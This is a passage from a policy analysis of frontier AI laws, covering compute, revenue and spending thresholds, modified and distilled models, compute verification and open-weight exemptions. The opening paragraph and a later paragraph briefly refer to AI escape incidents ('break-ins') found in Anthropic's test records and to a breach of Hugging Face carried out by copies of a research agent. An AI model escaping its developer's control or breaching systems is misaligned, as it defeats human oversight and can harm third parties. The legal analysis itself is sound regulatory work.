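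The duty could more easily discourage companies from looking for past incidents. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only because it chose to search its old test records. Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one, so a company that doesn't search its records may have nothing to report. Legislators could require developers to keep test records and check them for escapes. Companies would then benefit less from not looking, but every test would cost more.

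## Thresholds of compute, cost and revenue

A company whose models and revenue stay below the laws' thresholds avoids most of the duties those laws place on frontier developers. How much risk this leaves uncovered depends on how closely compute, cost and revenue track a model's capabilities.

### Why legislators chose training compute

A developer has to reserve chips and set a budget before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take before there is a model to test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, adds that the figure can be audited afterwards and compared between companies. An auditor can calculate it from how many chips the developer used, how fast they ran and for how long, without having to judge which abilities are dangerous.

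Compute was also a good predictor of capability when the EU drafted its AI Act. According to Epoch AI, pre-training then took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, and more compute reliably produced a stronger model.

A compute threshold also spares small developers. The legislature's findings in SB 53, as published by AGORA, include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A university group that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP can tell without a lawyer or a safety test that it is ten thousand times below California's threshold.

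Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, passing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission's guidelines allow organisations to contest the presumption.

Those guidelines, published in July 2025, also give a lower, indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model above this figure that generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text, will normally count as general-purpose, but one that can only transcribe recordings will not. A company that trains a chatbot model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and sells it in the EU therefore has the basic duties on documentation and copyright, but not the systemic-risk duties unless its model qualifies on other grounds.

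The American states use a clear threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. It alone determines whether a general model counts as a frontier model, regardless of how dangerous the model is. The proposed FRONTIER Act uses the same figure.

### Better training methods

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that took C operations when a law was written will take C/g^t operations t years later. The table applies this formula over two years at two assumed rates. Estimates of the real rate vary, partly because researchers measure different abilities.

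| Compute needed at the start | After two years at 3× a year | After two years at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10^26 FLOP (US threshold) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

At the slower rate, a model as capable as one that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would fall below the threshold in the American laws after two years but still just exceed the European one. At the faster rate, it would fall below both. The EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. After three years at the faster rate, matching a model trained with that much compute in 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the indicative figure for general-purpose models.

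Whether a compute threshold creates a loophole depends on how the law describes the danger. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that only matches the best models of 2023 no longer meets that definition, so little is lost if it falls below the threshold. SB 53 describes the danger in absolute terms, by the number of people hurt or the cost of the damage. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer trained it with only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold would be a loophole for that model.

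California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework addressed mainly to the US government, also accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

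### Reasoning and inference compute

Epoch AI thinks regulators could cope with better pre-training by updating the threshold from time to time. It thinks the harder problem is that developers now spend compute in several ways, some of which add much more capability per operation than others.

Its main example compares GPT-4o and o1, two models OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o was a conventional chatbot model, and o1 was a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent in its strongest setting. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

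*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. If o1 took a tenth more compute, its total would be about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both models would be above the European threshold and below the American one, so neither threshold would distinguish between them.

The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the compute figures and Epoch AI is not sure that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The o1 model also had both extra training and more inference compute, so the scores do not show how much each contributed. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the effect of training more clearly. It scored 10 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. That training used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training of the underlying model.

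The EU and the American states count reasoning training towards their thresholds but give it no extra weight. They do not count the inference compute that customers or staff use after training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that multiplying inference compute by ten can improve performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by three to ten. On those figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 if it used between 10 and about 125 times as much compute on each task. In Ord's own example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute.

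Few companies could afford that for every request from millions of customers. But Ord points out that someone might do it for a small number of important tasks. A person trying to make a chemical weapon, for example, needs good answers to only a few questions. A developer with a large data centre could also afford it for its own research.

This method has limits. Performance often reaches a plateau that extra inference cannot overcome without new research, and the gains are largest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The plateaus have been moving, though. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. He thinks that OpenAI's "deep research" tool, which is based on o3, may well outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while remaining below that threshold itself.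 By contrast, he notes that Grok 4, released by xAI in 2025, used about 10^26 FLOP after pre-training without any large improvement that he could see.

The Hugging Face breach shows that running many copies of a model can also add to the danger. Most of the agents were copies of a single research model, and one copy working alone might have achieved much less. Yet the model's training compute, and so its legal status, would have been the same however many copies OpenAI ran.

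The EU's code of practice makes developers take inference compute into account, but only for models that are already covered.

### How many models will pass each threshold

A fixed threshold can also cover too much. Spending on compute has grown so fast that an amount only a few companies could afford in 2023 is becoming common. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26, according to estimates that Kumar and Manning cite.

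To forecast later totals, Kumar and Manning first projected how much compute the world would devote to AI. They assumed it would grow about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest used about 90 per cent of the training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

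The table gives the median number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

| Training compute | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Over 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, the real totals fell within its ranges. This is encouraging but not a strong test, because they built the method using data from the same years. Their database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

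The totals do not predict how many models the laws will cover, because they include, for example, models sold only in China and leave out versions that other companies have modified. They also overstate the work for developers, since a company with six frontier models needs only one safety framework under SB 53. The increase could still mean much more work for a regulator that has to read a separate report on every model.

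Whether the laws would then cover too many models depends, again, on their purpose. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2028 will probably be at least as capable as one trained with the same amount in 2025. If the older model deserved scrutiny because it could help someone make a weapon, so does the newer one, even if 80 others are like it. But if the aim is to watch the few models whose abilities nobody has seen before, most of those 80 will be a distraction.

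A fixed compute threshold can be both too high and too low. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given dangerous ability, while larger budgets increase the compute used for the most advanced models. Raising the threshold to keep the number of covered models manageable would exempt dangerous models that need less compute, but lowering it to include them would also cover many more harmless models.

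### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also examine thresholds set relative to the largest training run so far. A law might cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing model. If that model had used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would rise whenever someone trained a model with more compute.

This would keep the number of new models covered each year fairly stable. The median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, and the 90 per cent ranges for individual years all fall between 6 and 35. By comparison, the median forecasts imply that about 48 new models will pass the EU's fixed threshold in 2028.

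However, a moving threshold would exempt models from the law for reasons unrelated to their safety. Suppose a company plans a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a competitor then finishes one with 10^27. The threshold rises to 10^26, and the first company's model is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before. The regulator would also need to know about the largest training run, and the developer might have kept the resulting model secret.

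A moving threshold would also make developers less certain whether the law will cover them. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, but a large training run and the work that follows can last longer than that. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, the law requires it to consider whether developers could tell before training if they would be covered. A moving threshold would make that harder to tell.

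### Tests of revenue, cost and spending

Legislators add monetary thresholds because compliance is expensive and they want the heaviest duties to fall on companies that can afford them. SB 53 first set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

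Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it lags behind the technology. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a start-up that earns $200 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028, even if it released one of the world's strongest models in the spring of 2027.

Revenue thresholds also differ in which revenue they count. SB 53 counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large developer from the start. The AI Kill Switch Act, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, counts only revenue from the AI technology itself, so it would not cover the supermarket chain until its AI products had earned $500 million.

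A test of training cost has a different weakness. Under the $100 million test in California's SB 1047, developers would have used the average price of cloud computing at the start of training, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same sum without a compute figure, and refers to the "prevailing market price", which the Secretary of Homeland Security determines.

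The bill does not specify the date of that price. Suppose a company develops a system with computing power worth $120 million, and cloud prices then fall by 30 per cent. The same computing power would now cost $84 million. If the Secretary used current prices, the law would no longer cover the system, even though the system had not changed.

Even with a fixed date, cheaper computing weakens a cost test. If the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as much before its next model reaches $100 million. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for the same ability. Both changes make it easier to build a dangerous model below a cost threshold, but only better training methods affect a threshold in FLOP.

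Anthropic's 2026 framework proposes a spending test as an alternative to a revenue test. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company has since shared a private draft of a federal bill based on the framework, although the draft may use different figures. The spending test fills a real gap, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it would also bind competitors that have raised large sums but earn little.

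### A well-funded laboratory with no product

Suppose investors give a new laboratory in San Francisco $6 billion. It spends $2 billion a year on AI research and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using computing power worth well over $100 million. The laboratory uses the model to automate its own research, sells nothing, and has no larger company controlling it.

| Law or proposal | Test of money | Result for the laboratory |
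|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None for systemic risk | Exceeds the compute threshold, but probably has no duties while it keeps the model and its use outside the EU |
| California SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | A frontier developer, but not a large one |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing power worth over $100 million, and at least $500 million in revenue from the technology | Not covered, because it has no revenue and no customers |
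| FRONTIER Act | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Passes the spending test but probably fails the revenue test |
| Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Covered |

Under SB 53, the laboratory would have to report a critical safety incident, but it would not have to publish a framework, explain how it protects the model's weights or summarize the risks of internal use for the state. The state might therefore not learn about the model until after it had caused a death.

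This is a loophole by the law's own standards. SB 53 addresses the risk that a frontier model will escape its developer's control, and the laboratory's model poses that risk whether or not anyone pays for it. The law also requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes that would keep the definition of a large developer focused on "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with $6 billion is well resourced, and it is not one of the small companies behind the frontier that the legislature wanted to spare.

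The result would be different if a large technology company controlled the laboratory, because SB 53 would count the parent's revenue. A minority investment would not have this effect, since the law defines an affiliate by control.

The FRONTIER Act nearly covers the laboratory, but it requires both spending and revenue. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives does not define "gross revenues", so officials might argue that interest counts. At 4 per cent, $6 billion would earn $240 million in its first year, well over the $50 million required. It would be simpler to replace "both" with "either" and keep the $1 billion spending figure, but $50 million in revenue would then be enough on its own, so the drafters would need to raise the revenue figure.

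### Compute as a first filter

Some critics would rather regulate companies than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this "entity-based" regulation in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If duties depend on the company, it can't avoid them by splitting its compute among several smaller models or shifting it from training to inference. Ord thinks the approach may also help with unreleased models.

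Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, challenged the thresholds themselves in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones.

Defenders reply that compute was meant to pick out models for closer examination, not to measure danger. Kumar and Manning, citing work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describe it as an initial filter. Epoch AI criticizes compute thresholds but also thinks they can serve this purpose, because the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear first in models that use the most compute. Ord adds that large models benefit from extra inference too, so a small model that catches up with an older large model may still be well behind the newest large models.

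This argument is a good defence of using compute as a first filter, followed by a closer look at the model. The EU allows for that closer look at models on either side of its threshold. California doesn't, so compute alone decides whether a model is covered. The advisers Newsom appointed after his veto had warned against relying on a single measure, and recommended that policymakers be able to change the measures as well as the threshold values.

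Covering too many models does little harm under SB 53, because its duties are mostly to write, publish and report, and the expensive ones fall on large developers. Failing to cover a dangerous model could do much more harm. A spending test would cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing, but it would miss a team of 20 people who find a cheap way to train a model that can attack power grids, because their compute, revenue and spending would all be low. Only a test of the model's abilities would reveal the danger, and someone would first need a reason to run it.

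## Modified and distilled models

A developer can make a capable model by training an existing model further or by training a new model on an existing model's answers. The developer's own training run may be small, but the finished model has most of the original's abilities. Whether a law covers the finished model depends on which computation the law counts and which company it holds responsible.

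### What the EU counts

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP refers to the cumulative compute used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

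A developer that starts from someone else's weights must count the compute that went into those weights. It must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model produces), unless the data is publicly accessible. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, uses AlphaGo Zero to show how much computation can fall outside the training step. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation.

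Developers can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training reward models, which score another model's answers. The most disputed exclusion is the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

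Suppose a company has trained a base model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A third of that compute is 10^25 FLOP.

| Modification | Compute added | Share of the base model's compute | Does a modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company trains the model on medical texts | 8 × 10^24 | 27% | Normally not |
| One company trains it at length on computer code | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Normally yes |
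| Three companies modify it in turn | 6 × 10^24 each, 1.8 × 10^25 in total | 20% each, 60% in total | Normally none of them |

The company that works on code must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. Its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so much extra training would change the model's risks.

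The rule uses a share of the original model's training compute instead of a fixed amount because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the modifier uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

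The one-third rule never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by that developer is part of the same model's life cycle, however much compute it uses.

The guidelines have no rule for adding up modifications by different companies. In the last row of the table, the original developer could hardly foresee what three other companies would do one after another, yet none of the three has a provider's duties. It is also unclear whether the third company should compare its work with the base model or with the version it received, which by then has taken 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the finished model poses a new systemic risk, this gap is a loophole. The European Commission could reply that the one-third threshold is only an indicator, but the third company's own change may be small. The Commission's *General FAQ* also states that modifiers become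 providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one-third.

There is another gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, or 22 per cent. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the modifier is normally not a provider, and the original developer's model never reached the threshold, so nobody has systemic-risk duties for the finished model. The original developer would have had those duties if it had done the extra training itself. The same thing can happen with any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

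The one-third threshold also looks high for identifying significant changes. The reasoning training behind o1 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero probably took no more than about a fifth of the pre-training compute, so a downstream company that did the same would stay well below the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning with about 2 per cent of its original compute. Removing a model's safeguards can also take very little compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

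The Commission has said that it may revise the guidelines as technology changes, but there is no good evidence that it has done so. In May 2026, its publication page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 text. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date of the known version.

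### Fine-tuning under American laws

In New York and California, the compute a developer later uses to fine-tune its own model counts towards the threshold. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 a year later, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model.

The law is less clear if a different company does the later training. The finished model took just as much compute, but neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself. Since the duties fall on the company that trained the frontier model, the likelier reading is that neither company has them. The gap resembles the European one, except that no state official can bring the model under the law on other grounds.

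*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how California's vetoed SB 1047 treated modified models. Fine-tuning a model above the bill's main threshold would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Unmodified copies, copies with less fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software would have been "covered model derivatives". Because the bill protected anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, the original developer would have remained responsible for a lightly modified copy.

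The bill's fixed amount was 30 per cent of the original compute for a base model of 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third. It was only 3 per cent for a base model of 10^27, so the bill would have been much stricter than the EU about modifying the largest models. But its fine-tuning rule applied only to models it already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a model of 10^25 operations would apparently not have counted towards the threshold.

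### The dispute over distillation

A distilled student model has its own weights, so its developer is usually the provider of a new model and the one-third rule does not help. People disagree about how much of the teacher model's compute to count.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose work includes safety standards, leaves the compute used to train the teacher model out of the student model's total. In a paper on compute accounting, Stephen Casper and his co-authors call this omission a loophole. They argue that the student benefits from the teacher's training even though the student's developer does not have to repeat it.

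Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model, 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private answers with it, and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model on those answers.

| Accounting rule | Compute counted for the student | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own training only | 4 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission: adds the private answers | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum: leaves out the teacher's training | At most 6 × 10^24 | No |
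| Erben and colleagues: add the teacher's answers if they are specific to this student | 4 × 10^24 or 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Everything upstream, including the teacher's training | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

Counting the teacher's training multiplies the Commission's figure by six and reverses the legal result. Under the American state laws, even the largest figure is below the 10^26 threshold, so the choice of counting rule would not change the student model's legal status.

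In the EU, the student would still be a general-purpose model, so its provider would have the basic documentation and copyright duties but not the systemic-risk duties. That exclusion is a loophole if the student performs almost as well as a frontier teacher, because it then carries the risk the systemic-risk duties were written for, but it does no harm if the student has lost most of the teacher's more dangerous abilities. The Commission could designate a dangerous student individually, but someone would have to notice it first.

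Pistillo and Villalobos are particularly concerned about a developer that never sells the teacher model. The public would see only a student model below the threshold, and the law might not cover the teacher either if the company used it only internally and outside the EU.

When the same company develops both models, the Commission could argue that the student is a later stage of the teacher and is subject to the same duties. The guidelines treat a provider's later development work as part of one model's life cycle, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next. However, they also exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, and they do not explain how to reconcile the two passages.

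### Proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos propose changing the thresholds for several of these cases. They wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, and their American proposals concern President Biden's executive order, which no longer applies. The proposals could still serve as models for the state laws.

For fine-tuning, they would count the extra compute towards the legal threshold only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one modification or several. They base this figure on a study of how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. In that study, the error is roughly proportional to C^−0.15, where C is compute, and varies by about 1 per cent by chance. A drop of 2 per cent is therefore enough to detect a real improvement, and it requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute. They round this 14.4 per cent increase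 up to 15.

This identifies the smallest improvement a researcher could reliably detect, which is not the same as the smallest dangerous one. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

The rule adds up successive modifications. If five companies each add 10 per cent to a base model, the second takes the total past the 15 per cent threshold. But the second company has to know what the first one did, and the original developer may not know that either company exists. A law that used this rule could require each modifier to pass on a running total with the model.

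For distillation, they suggest covering a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold. In the example above, this would cover the student in the EU. Alternatively, regulators could lower the threshold about tenfold for models built by reusing others, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. This would cover the student in the EU but not in the United States.

The tenfold figure is at the high end of their evidence. They cite one distilled model that needed 50 times less compute than the model it learned from, but in another set of experiments distillation saved only 60 per cent, a factor of 2.5. They also treat a student model a tenth of its teacher's size as having needed a tenth of the compute, although size and training compute are different measures. They concede that most of the experiments were not designed to measure such savings. A factor of 2.5 would put the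 European threshold for distilled models at 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

They propose similar reductions for model expansion, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model. Published compute savings range from 20 to 76 per cent, so they suggest a European threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24.

At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Pistillo and Villalobos argue that regulators could manage that number. It has probably grown a great deal since. Distillation is also cheap enough for small groups, and a team of six developed one of the models Pistillo and Villalobos cite.

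### The case for counting less

Most modifiers are much less able than the original developer to meet a provider's duties. A company of 12 people that adapts a large model to answer questions about tenancy law, for example, would not have seen the original training data and could not afford to repeat months of tests for cyberattack or weapons risks. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with all of a provider's duties.

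A great many companies modify existing models. Pistillo and Villalobos report that by the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning a model typically costs less than 1 per cent of what pre-training does. If every modified copy of a systemic-risk model carried full duties, the AI Office would receive thousands of reports about models that differ only in tone or subject.

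Counting all upstream compute would also cover harmless models. A developer might use the teacher in the example to train a small chatbot for cheap phones. The teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP would count towards the chatbot's total even if the chatbot could barely summarise an email. If 50 companies did the same, the law would count the teacher's training 50 times. Each developer could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but would have to produce the evidence.

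Erben and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot easily tell whether a dataset contains a model's outputs, or which model produced them. Even with full records, nobody knows how to calculate what share of a student model's ability came from the teacher model's training. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a frozen teacher's compute only when it is used to produce outputs that depend on the student being trained. For merged models, they would count any shared base only once.

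These are good arguments for sparing a company that adapts or distils somebody else's model. They are much weaker for a company that distils its own, because it knows how much compute the teacher took, has the teacher's test results and can test the student in the same way. A law could therefore extend the teacher's duties to students made by the same company or its affiliates, while counting less of the teacher's compute for outsiders. It would also need a way to cover an outsider whose student turns out to be dangerous, such as the Commission's power of designation.

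### Checking what developers declare

Any accounting rule relies heavily on figures that developers calculate themselves. Erben and colleagues divide the problem into checking declared figures and finding undeclared training runs.

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method takes the earlier calculation from chips, speed and time and multiplies it by the share of peak speed that the chips actually reached. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second run for 60 days at 40 per cent of that peak, the total is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The other method uses the model's design. For many language models, compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

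The two results in this example are close enough to support each other, and both would contradict a declared figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, so a small mismatch does not prove that a declared figure is wrong. They recommend that developers report the figures from both methods. The Commission lets developers choose one method and accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. A developer could therefore declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

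Distillation makes these checks harder. A company that trains a student model on answers bought from another developer cannot see how much compute the teacher model used to produce them, because the teacher ran on someone else's chips. If several models share those chips, the usage records may not show which model produced the answers.

To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as banks must identify theirs under money-laundering rules. Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers, and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The performance check would probably flag many distilled models too, since they often perform better than their own compute would suggest. The check alone could not show whether the developer had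 used a teacher model or understated its compute.

According to the study, regulators probably cannot verify compute comprehensively under present law. It is unclear whether the AI Act lets the AI Office demand customer data from cloud companies, which may refuse on confidentiality grounds. Much of the hardware is also outside Europe. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But a developer that has trained a large teacher model in secret and sells only the student may not be among the companies the AI Office asks.

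## How the law treats open-weight models

Laws vary widely in how they treat developers that publish their models' weights. The EU exempts some of them from a few documentation duties, while California and New York give them no exemptions. The broadest exclusions are in US export controls and, according to press reports, the White House testing framework.

### Open-source systems and open-source models

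The EU AI Act has separate exemptions for AI systems and for general-purpose models. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, put to prohibited uses or subject to transparency duties. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide from Linux Foundation Europe, points out that this leaves only minimal-risk systems, which have no duties anyway. An open-source spam filter, for example, would have no duties even without the exemption.

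Published weights are a model, not a system, so their developer has to rely on Article 53(2). Together with Article 54(6), it removes three duties and leaves two in place.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model that meets the conditions | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build the model into their own systems | Yes | No | Yes |
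| An authorised representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity under Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

The first two duties do not apply because the legislators considered a model transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The copyright policy and training summary are still required because, according to *Recital 104* of the EU AI Act, published weights do not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

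The exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk, either by passing the compute threshold or because the Commission designates it. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it under a suitable licence normally needs only the copyright policy and the summary. If it used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be presumed to have every duty in the table.

### Conditions on the licence

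Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), an open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if it has a free and open-source licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms, but it may not limit the model to research or require a separate licence for commercial use or for companies with more than a certain number of users. For security reasons, developers may verify who downloads the model, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

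The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph rules out any limit on use apart from terms about credit and sharing. A later one allows specific, proportionate and objective restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The later paragraph deals with safety directly, so it probably prevails. In that case, a ban on using a model to design weapons should be acceptable, but a ban on using it to compete with the developer would not be.

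The MIT licence easily meets these conditions because it lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under this licence in June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But GLM-5.2 might still not be exempt. US government evaluators thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and a model that capable might present systemic risk.

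Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License does not qualify for the exemption. It is free for almost everyone, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Very few companies are that large, but the guidelines list user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence. The exemption depends on the terms offered to everyone, so Meta could not claim it for a model under this licence even if the only European user were a company with 12 employees. The licence also has a policy against harmful uses such as weapons development. Much of that policy might pass as a safety restriction, but the user threshold alone disqualifies the licence.

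### Charging for an open model

The developer must not charge for access to the model or for the right to use, modify or share it. The Commission interprets this broadly, so a developer loses the exemption if it offers the model free to universities but charges businesses, requires users to buy support to get the model, or offers the model only on its own website and makes visitors pay or view advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data only for security.

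A company can sell optional services without losing the exemption. For example, it can post a model's weights for free download and also sell access to a copy on its own servers, because customers who don't want to pay can run the model themselves. It can also sell a premium version with extra features.

Finally, the developer must publish enough information for others to use the model, including its capabilities, limitations and technical requirements. It does not have to publish the training data or code, so many models that qualify would not meet stricter definitions of open source.

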